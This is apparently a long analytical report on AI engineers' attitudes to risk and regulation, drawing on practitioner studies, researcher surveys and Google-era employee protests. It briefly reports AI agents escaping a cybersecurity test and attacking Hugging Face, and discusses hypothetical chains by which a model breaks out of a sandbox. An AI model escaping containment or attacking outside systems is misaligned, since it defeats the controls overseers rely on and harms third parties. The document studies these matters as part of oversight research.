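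However, engineers who dismiss a danger have not always looked for a mechanism that could cause it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose governance team prepared templates, workflows and training for responsible AI, which most practitioners ignored. One data scientist, asked about possible concerns, immediately answered that the project had none. One developer said she would use the templates only if she had to. An engineer who answers as quickly as the data scientist did hasn't worked out how the model could cause harm, so the problem is too little mechanistic reasoning. The study proposes to persuade such engineers with "sticky stories", or memorable accounts of harm.

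Developers seem to find physical injury easier to take seriously, perhaps because they can picture how it would happen. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a small interview study, developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm, and one who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. The developers still passed the main responsibility to their users.

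McNamara and colleagues tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, changes what developers would do. They randomly split 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers into two groups and asked them to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. One group read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The other read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced 11 software dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure".

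The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular action, compared with 59% of those who didn't. With only about 50 people in each group, this gap could easily be chance. Both groups had also read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance.

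One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen case. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them would have written software to evade the test. Judging by the response counts, 12 of the other 44 students and 42 of the 105 professionals would have written it. Only one of the professionals mentioned Volkswagen. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so knowing about the case may not explain their answers. But we would expect this result if people trained in mechanistic reasoning learn more from a case where they can see how the harm came about than from a list of principles.

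All of these answers were about an imaginary job. McNamara and colleagues chose that method partly because people in their pilot interviews were uncomfortable talking about their own dilemmas.

### Problems the company is already solving

Once a lab sets up a team to measure a risk, everyone else can think of the risk as that team's responsibility. If Ruth's colleagues know that she tests the sandbox, they have less reason to worry about it themselves, and no obvious reason to want an outside auditor. General trust in the employer can have the same effect. One private-sector participant in Orr and Davis's study called their company "highly, highly ethical" and relied on its motto for guidance, but could not remember what its initials stood for.

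Companies now handle these problems more systematically. Deng and colleagues report that before 2023 responsible AI work usually depended on individual enthusiasts, while later studies describe specialised jobs and established procedures for testing fairness. In one of the studies, 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 thought that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

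However, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Practitioners described teams without enough staff or time, and feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Some said colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with better resources. Evidently, many of the people closest to the problem do not believe their company is solving it. Most still seem to complain to their own managers, though a few studies recommend giving practitioners ways to raise concerns outside the company.

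The review also contains evidence that engineers do not reliably notice when a test is misleading. Deng and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results to defend their model. Mechanistic reasoning requires knowledge of the particular mechanism, and engineers can put too much trust in a number, just as anyone can.

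Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, but its findings are not favorable to the industry. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people each. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The literature is mostly about fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, with much less on whether an agent could break out of a sandbox.

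### Selection or training

Engineers may also have differed from other people before they learned to reason mechanistically. In 1972, the political scientist Everett Ladd and the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset published an analysis of a survey of just over 60,000 American university teachers, including 4,382 engineers. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics, politics varied sharply by field, and physicists were the most liberal group in the natural sciences and engineering.

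Physicists reason mechanistically at least as much as engineers do, so that habit cannot explain why the engineers were less liberal. AIP reports that Ladd and Lipset offered two explanations: fields that prize originality tend to be more liberal, and physicists have little contact with business. If the second is right, the difference comes from whom engineers work with and for. But a single survey can't show whether contact with business changed engineers' politics or whether people who were comfortable with business chose engineering. Also, its respondents were professors in 1969, who are very different from AI engineers today.

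*Engineers of Jihad* (2016), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, reports that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamist radicals. The sample, as Cherif (2016) describes it, included 497 radicals from Muslim countries and 344 who were born or grew up in the West. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science website, Gambetta and Hertog said this was not simply because terrorist groups wanted people with technical skills, since engineers were no more likely than other graduates to make bombs or do other technical jobs. Engineers also turned up on the far right in Germany, Russia and the United States, but hardly ever on the far left.

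Gambetta and Hertog attribute part of this to personality. In surveys from several countries, engineering graduates were on average more easily disgusted, more attached to their own group and more in need of certainty. An engineer with a strong need for certainty might well prefer to leave political questions to someone else. But surveys of graduates can't show whether people acquired these traits at university or chose engineering because they already had them. Crace (2017), reviewing the book, complained that it bases too much theory on one correlation. Average personality differences between large groups of graduates are also of very little use in predicting whether a particular engineer would defy a manager.

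The other part of their explanation is about jobs. Engineers in Muslim countries turned to radical groups when the economy worsened and ambitious graduates could not find the careers they had expected. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers have had good prospects, they were not over-represented in these groups, which personality alone would not explain. The American Association of Engineers also grew when young engineers were badly off and shrank when they prospered, although joining a professional association is otherwise very different from joining a radical group. Both cases suggest that well-paid AI engineers would be slow to turn against their employers, whatever their personalities.

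Cech's study is better evidence on the effect of training because it followed the same students over time. Their interest in public welfare fell after they enrolled, so who chooses engineering can't explain the fall. But the study surveyed only engineering students, so it can't rule out a similar fall among students of other subjects. Interest also failed to recover among graduates who took engineering jobs, but this may be because those who kept or regained it went into other work.

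Laws also seem to affect how practitioners think. Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and that they often credited European data protection law for this. Technical training is unlikely to explain the difference, since European and American practitioners presumably learn much the same mathematics and programming.

Selection at AI labs works partly in the opposite direction, because a lab may employ some people who joined out of worry about AI and others who never thought much about the danger. Both groups can be very good at mechanistic reasoning.

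### How two engineers can disagree about the same chain

Suppose Ruth reports her chain to the research lead, who limits the download machine to software sites and deletes the login key. He is satisfied because he has repaired the fault. Ruth is more worried than before, because nobody had looked for this chain until she did, and she doubts that it is the only one. Both are reasoning mechanistically, but they disagree about what someone has to show before the release. The lead wants to see a specific path to harm before he will delay, whereas Ruth wants a good reason to think that no such path remains.

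Engineers can list every connection out of a sandbox, but they can't list everything that a large model might try, so whoever has to prove their case will tend to lose. If the lab's rule is to release a system unless someone shows that it is dangerous, technical reasoning favours release, and engineers who respect evidence will accept this even when they are uneasy. The same respect for evidence favours delay if the lab has to show that the system is safe. Who bears the burden of proof might therefore matter more than anything about the engineers themselves. A law that put that burden on the lab would give engineers' doubts a force that they lack when their employer sets the rule.

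Engineers can also start from different assumptions about what the model is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) An engineer who thinks of the model as a tool will look for faults in the sandbox and mistakes by the user, while one who thinks of it as an agent will also consider how the model itself might search for a way around the sandbox. Both can reason correctly from their assumptions and reach opposite conclusions about whether the sandbox is good enough.

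The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. They might worry more if they heard the arguments, or they may not have read about the danger because they already found it implausible.

### How to separate habit from incentive

An engineer who stays silent because she wants a demonstrated mechanism looks the same from outside as one who is protecting the value of her shares. Researchers would find it hard to distinguish them through interviews, since few people will say that they kept quiet for money, and some may not know that they did. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies.

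A better experiment would give people a written account of a failed safety test and ask whether the company should delay the release. The researchers would randomly vary whether the model belonged to the participant's employer or a rival, and whether the account included a traced chain like Ruth's or only the result. They would recruit AI engineers, as well as lawyers and sales staff from the same labs, who own similar shares but have different training.

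Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the engineers would delay a rival lab's release but only 40% would delay their own lab's. If the lab's lawyers show the same 20-point gap, working for the lab explains it better than technical reasoning does. But if the engineers treat both labs alike, and seeing the steps that lead to the danger raises their support for delay from 30% to 70% while barely changing the lawyers' support, then technical reasoning matters a great deal. It would help oversight, though, only when someone has already traced those steps.

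The account would have to describe identical safeguards at both companies, because an engineer might otherwise reasonably trust her own lab more because she knows it better. Participants would also risk nothing by answering, so the researchers could offer to send each participant's signed opinion to an outside auditor and count how many accept.

Another approach would be to survey the same engineers before they join a lab, while they work there, and after they have left and sold their shares. If an engineer starts to support compulsory audits a few months after leaving, their training has not changed, so a change in incentives is the more likely cause. However, some people leave because they have already changed their minds, so the most informative cases would be engineers who had to leave for unrelated reasons, such as the lab closing their office.

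## What do AI engineers say about risk and regulation?

Existing surveys are much cruder than either of these designs. Most sample people who have published AI research, and most respondents work at universities. The surveys give a fair idea of how the wider field thinks about risk, and sometimes of how company researchers differ from academics, but they contain little about the employees of AI labs.

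### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which took place in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026. According to a Czech news article, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered a question about the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 18%. About a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part.

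AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the previous round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on which version of the question they saw, so it is hard to know whether researchers became more worried between the two rounds. The 2024 answers also came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

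For years, AI Impacts has also asked, in much the same words, whether society should give AI safety research more priority. In 2016, 49% of respondents said it should, compared with 68% in a separate 2019 survey and 70% when AI Impacts asked again in 2023. This is the clearest change over time in any of these surveys, but support for safety research does not imply support for oversight, since a lab can double its research budget without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

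In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking researchers for the probability of human extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as forecasters, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust her surveys are.

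### What researchers worry about most

The UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, ran its own survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. It compiled a list of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

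Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of these researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as evidence that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

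This is more compatible with AI Impacts than it seems. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still write "fake news", because fake news is already here. The format also matters, because a question about the single biggest worry is bound to produce small numbers for nearly everything. When the same UCL survey let people tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation, almost nine times the share who wrote it down unprompted. Still, the unprompted answers suggest that extinction is not what most researchers think of first, and a campaign for oversight that focuses on little else may not appeal to them.

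The newest and smallest poll is by Cybernews, a technology news site, which questioned 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. When asked whether an AI that can improve itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, wrote that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development. This is probably the same poll, with those who would stop added to those who would slow down. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 would have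 a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 40% figure.

### University and company researchers

At least three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The remaining 23% worked in industry or the public sector, so at most about 980 were company researchers, and an unknown number of these worked at AI labs.

Company researchers were more likely than the others to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). None of these differences is large, and the two groups gave similar answers on several questions.

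Answers to one of those questions could conflict with employers' interests. The UCL team asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their text or images. Among academics, 47% said yes, as did 43% of researchers in industry, a difference that was not statistically significant. Such a rule would be very expensive for AI labs because they train their models on enormous amounts of other people's work. If industry researchers simply repeated what suits companies, far fewer of them should have supported it. However, many of them presumably work for firms that don't train large models and would lose nothing from the rule. The rule also concerns copyright, not safety.

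The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a wider gap on trust between experts at universities and those at private companies. Between August and October 2024 it surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, mostly people who had presented work at AI conferences. Around six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with around four in ten at private companies. Company staff could be showing loyalty to their employers, or they may know about precautions that academics can't see. Academics who distrust companies are also less likely to work for one.

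The 2019 survey had already asked AI researchers how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest. The survey team contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of two leading conferences, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which uses the survey's data. Just over 500 answered the governance questions. They put a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations, a moderate amount in most Western technology companies, and much less in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries.

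In 2024, a majority of the UCL respondents thought that the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research. This doesn't establish that trust in the industry has fallen since 2019, because the respondents to the two surveys were different people and answered different questions. A researcher can trust Google to behave decently and still resent how much of the field's agenda it sets.

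### Safety researchers and everyone else at a lab

Safety researchers give higher estimates of catastrophe than the field as a whole, though the gap is smaller than one might expect. An informal 2021 survey asked people who work on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for such an outcome caused by too little technical safety research, and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. These outcomes are broader than extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* marks which respondents worked at OpenAI; none gave DeepMind as their employer.

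More recently, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, interviewed 22 people and has published 12 of the interviews, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish said he left Anthropic because real government oversight was needed.

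Ladish's answer is about oversight, whereas Nanda's is about risk. Nanda could give that answer whether he supported strict regulation or trusted his own team to cope. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and safety teams are over-represented. Ladish also runs Palisade, so he is not an independent source.

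The views of such people may not be typical of AI engineers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. His colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make AI systems act on human values, agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger's figure is in line with the median in the AI Impacts survey. But both men are describing what their colleagues believe without having polled them, and the engineers who build a lab's billing system or make its chatbot answer faster may think quite differently. None of these surveys reports those engineers' views separately.

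People who worry about AI do not always want to slow it down. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that these researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or control as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. AI labs were founded to build AGI, so they presumably employ many people with that worry and many who want fast development, though these may not be the same people.

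### Who does not answer

One way a survey can miss lab staff is by not inviting them. AI Impacts, the UCL team and the 2019 researchers all found participants through published papers, which leaves out most product engineers and nearly all contractors. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this to get worse as companies dominate AI research and have reasons to keep it secret. Expert panels also include few lab staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, consulted 272 specialists in AI risk, and its table of participants lists nine people from frontier AI companies, 4% of those who gave an employer.

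Surveys also miss lab employees who are invited but don't reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared the people who answered the 2019 survey with those who did not, and found that respondents were more likely to work in academia. Lab employees may ignore a questionnaire because of a confidentiality agreement or because they are too busy with a release.

Low response rates matter most when the decision to reply depends on the opinion the survey measures. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 1,000 engineers, 300 of whom are seriously worried about its next model. If 20% of the worried engineers and 5% of the others reply to a survey, the researchers would receive 60 worried replies and 35 unworried ones, and would report that 63% of the lab's engineers are worried, though only 30% are. The response rate would be 9.5%, about the same as in the latest AI Impacts survey.

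The bias could also run the other way if worried engineers fear that their employers will find out what they wrote. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded to its 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits such as career stage, which can be looked up for people who didn't answer, but their opinions can't be checked the same way.

### Regulation in general and a rule for one's own employer

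AI researchers tend to favour regulation when asked about it in general terms. In the Pew survey, just over half of the experts worried more that the American government would regulate AI too little than too much, and the public's answers were almost the same. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. In their own survey, two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

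That last result is surprising, because practitioners in the interviews passed responsibility to clients and users. Perhaps the researchers took "the people who create AI systems" to mean companies, and did not imagine being held legally responsible themselves.

All of these statements are easy to accept because they don't specify who has to do what. Ruth's research lead could truthfully tell a pollster that he wants more regulation while thinking of fake videos, police use of face recognition, or a reckless rival. Just over half of Pew's experts also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. An engineer who wants good regulation but expects the government to do it badly may well oppose every bill that a legislature considers.

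A pollster could find out more by making the question gradually more specific:

1. Should governments do more to regulate AI?
2. Should the law require outside safety tests before a lab releases a new model?
3. Should the outside testers be able to delay a release?
4. Should they be able to delay your own lab's next release by three months, if your managers think it is safe?

Support would probably fall from each question to the next, and the last drop would be the most interesting because only the final question puts engineers in conflict with their employer. Some might have good reasons for saying no, such as knowing that their lab's tests are better than any outsider's, but it would still be useful to know how many say yes.

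The timing of a survey can have a similar effect. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Less than three weeks later, Cybernews asked researchers about slowing down, so an employee of either company who said yes was agreeing with their chief executive. The same answer in December 2024 would have been stronger evidence of independence from the employer. Irving went further than both men, telling Reuters that companies could stop without waiting for each other. A question about stopping alone would therefore have been a better test in October of whether the two companies' employees judged the issue independently.

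### Political donations

Donations are slightly more informative than survey answers, because they cost money and American campaigns must publish the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. In October 2020, the magazine WIRED reported that employees of six big technology companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet, had given nearly 20 times as much to Joe Biden's campaign as to Donald Trump's. In *Liberal and anti-establishment* (2023), the social scientists Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling concluded that American technology workers as a whole are both liberal and anti-establishment.

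Liberals may still oppose regulation of their own industry. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed American technology entrepreneurs for a 2019 article and found strong support for taxing and spending, but opposition to government regulation of business. Founders have more to lose from regulation than their staff do, but an engineer who dislikes the establishment could distrust regulators as much as bosses.

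Donations would be much better evidence in a race where an engineer and her employer disagree about a candidate's position on AI, and such races now exist. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group set up in 2025 that campaigns against candidates who want strict state laws on AI. An OpenAI engineer who gives $500 to one of those candidates has publicly opposed one of the most powerful people at her company, whereas a gift to Biden in 2020 would have annoyed few people at Google.

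### What engineers feel able to do

Even an engineer with firm opinions may not know how to act on them. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, campaigned for labs to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. An engineer who has never read her lab's policy can't know whether it would protect her, and a survey limited to opinions would not reveal this.

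In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb asked engineers what concerned them and what they could do about it. They surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21, on five continents. They let people name their own concerns, whereas most earlier research had asked whether practitioners followed a particular principle, such as fairness. People named military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising, among other concerns, which ranged in scale from a simple bug to whether their industry should exist.

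The main difficulty for these engineers was usually a lack of power to act on problems, rather than recognising them. Software engineers are better placed than most employees to make demands, but these engineers' companies often had incentives not to address the problems, and some engineers could not risk a dispute because their finances or immigration status were insecure. The respondents were not a random sample, and most did not work at AI labs, where salaries are higher.

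Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers needed to build collective power to resolve ethical problems, and that training them to spot these problems would not be enough.

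## What happened when technology workers opposed their employers together?

Google employees have been organizing since 2018, mostly to stop military contracts. Google gave way in the first of these disputes and has conceded very little since. Most participants were not AI engineers, but the disputes are the best record of how a company that builds advanced AI responds when its staff object together.

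### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. Journalists revealed Google's part in March 2018. In an open letter, employees asked Google to cancel the project and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Belfield puts the number of signers at 3,000 in April, while Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, put it at 5,000 in May. About a dozen employees reportedly resigned.

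In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and published a set of AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

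In June nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division added to the pressure from the letter by refusing to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates computers from outside networks. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military work, and Google reportedly postponed it. The refusal was harder for managers to ignore than a signature because few other people could do the work.

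Belfield explains the outcome partly through veto players, the people who must all agree before anything changes. Google's managers and the American government both wanted military AI work to become routine, and they seem to have thought they could decide this between themselves. They had not prepared for employees who could block it, and staff could not surprise them this way again.

Some of the organisers already doubted that protest would be enough. In August 2018 journalists revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Two employees who circulated a letter against it wrote anonymously that organising against "the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard", and compared the work to whack-a-mole. Google dropped Dragonfly too, but the two employees wanted a check that would still work when nobody was protesting. That is much closer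 to safety oversight than a demand to cancel one contract.

### The walkout and the ethics council

On 1 November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for part of the day, after The New York Times reported that Google had paid $90 million to an executive whom a colleague had accused of sexual misconduct. He denied the accusation. The organisers wanted equal pay, a public report on harassment, a safer way to report it, and an employee representative on the board. They also wanted an end to forced arbitration, meaning contract terms that send employees' complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

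Google ended forced arbitration, first for harassment claims only and from 2019 for all disputes with its full-time staff. It did not meet the protesters' demand to put an employee on the board. A director chosen by the staff could have questioned management about any project, including AI, so this was a stronger demand for oversight than the one in the Maven letter, even though the protest was about harassment.

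A few months later, staff pressure ended a form of AI oversight at Google. In March 2019, the company appointed a council of outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. One member ran a conservative think tank, and 2,556 employees signed a letter asking Google to remove her because of her record on immigration and on gay and transgender rights. Google dissolved the whole council in early April, about a week after announcing it. The employees had not asked Google to dissolve the council, which could only give advice, but the dispute they won left Google's AI work with less outside scrutiny than before.

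### Project Nimbus and the weapons pledge

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some of their employees opposed it from the start. On 16 April 2024, a few dozen people occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and demanded that the company drop the contract. Police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and, over the following days, dismissed about 50 people. It said all of them had taken part in the disruption, but the protest group said some had only been nearby.

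Abdalla thinks tech companies have learned from the earlier protests. They now retaliate more often, and some of their contracts forbid them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers. Google only had to let its Maven contract expire, but a company bound by such a clause would have to break its contract to satisfy its staff.

In February 2025 Google deleted the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on it, including for national security. Some employees complained on internal message boards, but no protest on the scale of 2018 followed. Nobody outside Google could enforce the promise, because staff had asked the company to bind itself.

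### Letters at Amazon and across rival labs

In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter objecting to the company's "warp-speed" approach to AI. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group, organised the letter. It called on Amazon to run its data centres on clean energy, prevent its AI from being used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation, and give ordinary employees a say in how the company uses AI. Amazon had announced about 14,000 office job cuts the month before, and the signers gave their job titles but not their names. Amazon defended its climate record and agreed to none of the demands.

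This letter comes closer to safety oversight than the petition against Maven, because its signers complained about the pace of AI development and wanted a permanent role for staff. But they worried mainly about emissions, jobs and state violence, and anonymity made signing much less risky.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at two competitors, Google and OpenAI, then published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which called on their companies' leaders to "continue to refuse" the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported about 175 early signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By 10 March the total was almost 900, Fortune (2026) reported.

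OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it respected both limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy.

It is unclear how much the signers were defying their employers. They were praising a competitor, which most companies would dislike, but they had some reason to think that senior people were on their side. The word "continue" suggests that they hoped their leaders already agreed, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had publicly supported Anthropic's position before more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to him separately to ask for the same limits.

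They wanted AI companies to restrain a customer, the government, and did not ask anyone to check their employers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes a different letter that staff groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published that week. These groups also wanted their companies to reject the Pentagon's demands, but they wanted to know about contracts with immigration enforcement agencies as well, and staff who can see the contracts can at least check what management tells them.

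Two months later, on 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse to let the Pentagon use the company's Gemini models for classified work. They included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and the request may have come too late, since Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* mentions a media report that the two sides had reached a deal.

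Google signed the Pentagon contract. Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, writes that Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, defended the contract the next day, and that it reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". Secrecy will also make it harder for staff to object to particular uses, because most of them will never learn what the Pentagon does with the models. Employees could organise against Maven because they found out about it, but they may not hear about its successor.

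### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not later

Belfield argued in 2020 that staff had won because their skills were scarce. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *No Simple Fix*, offer some support from a different kind of dispute. They examined 71 cases from 2008 to 2023 in which AI harmed people at work, for example when software assessed employees unfairly. In seven of these cases, software managed the workers, and workers who were hard to replace took action. Employers fixed the problem in six of the seven. But this is a small sample, and the cases are all known through the press. An employer can also usually correct software more cheaply than it can give up a defence contract.

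The scarcity of their skills cannot explain why staff lost later. By 2025 companies were reportedly offering a few AI researchers packages worth $100 million or more, so the best researchers should have had more power than in 2018. Ordinary programmers had less, particularly after Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and this may have hurt the Nimbus protesters. But most signers of the 2026 letter worked on AI, and many of them must have been hard to replace. They do not appear to have threatened to stop work or leave, and a scarce skill gives workers little power over a company that expects to keep using it. The nine engineers who refused to build the air gap, in contrast, did withhold their work.

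Publicity does not explain very well why some campaigns won and others lost, because newspapers around the world also covered the unsuccessful 2026 letter. Belfield had pointed out that Google depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, unlike Palantir, which sells software mainly to large clients and later took over much of the Maven work. But by 2026, OpenAI was also working with the Pentagon, so users who wanted to leave in protest had few alternatives.

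The size of the contract looks like a more promising explanation. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, and Nimbus $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. But two cases fit badly. Google gave up its chance at the far larger JEDI contract, though it admitted that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. The other case is the classified deal. The Pentagon had awarded Google an AI contract in 2025 worth at most $200 million, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, was taking in about $400 billion a year. If the classified deal was of a similar size, Google could easily have afforded to refuse it. Managers may have cared more about their relations with the government, especially after seeing how it treated Anthropic.

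Google became more willing to dismiss protesters over this period. It does not seem to have punished anyone for signing the Maven letter. After the walkout, two of its organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them, and by 2024 it was dismissing dozens of people. The protests also shrank. Between 4% and 6% of Alphabet's staff signed the Maven letter, depending on which count is right, and about 0.3% signed a letter in April 2026. Fear may explain part of the fall, although Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters for occupying offices, and signing a letter remained much safer. Alphabet had also more than doubled in size, many of the original organisers had left, and people had watched earlier campaigns fail.

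If signing was riskier than in 2018, the 600 signers were probably more committed on average than the 3,000, but they were also easier to ignore.

Microsoft is a useful comparison because its staff protested in the same period and lost. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list a July 2018 petition against its work for the American immigration agency, signed by 500 employees, and a February 2019 letter against a $479 million contract to supply the army with headsets, signed by 290 people. Microsoft competed with Google for the same engineers and faced scrutiny from the same newspapers, but it kept both contracts. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments.

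The favourable conditions of 2018 were therefore not enough by themselves. Compared with the Microsoft protest, the Google protest was several times larger and the contract was much smaller. Google's leaders also seem to have been less sure than Microsoft's that they wanted military work at all, though by 2025 they were sure enough to delete the weapons pledge. There are too few cases to say how much each difference mattered, but staff seem to do best when management is undecided and giving in would lose the company little money. An AI lab about to release an expensive new model would meet neither condition.

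### What the protests were about

Abdalla found 153 actions by workers, including protests, leaks, lawsuits and resignations, in American newspaper coverage of Google and Microsoft from the late 1980s to March 2025. The table combines some of the study's smaller categories.

| Main grievance | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and employment status | 43 | 28% |
| Diversity, gender, race and age | 24 | 16% |
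| War, including Israel and Palestine | 22 | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 16 | 10% |
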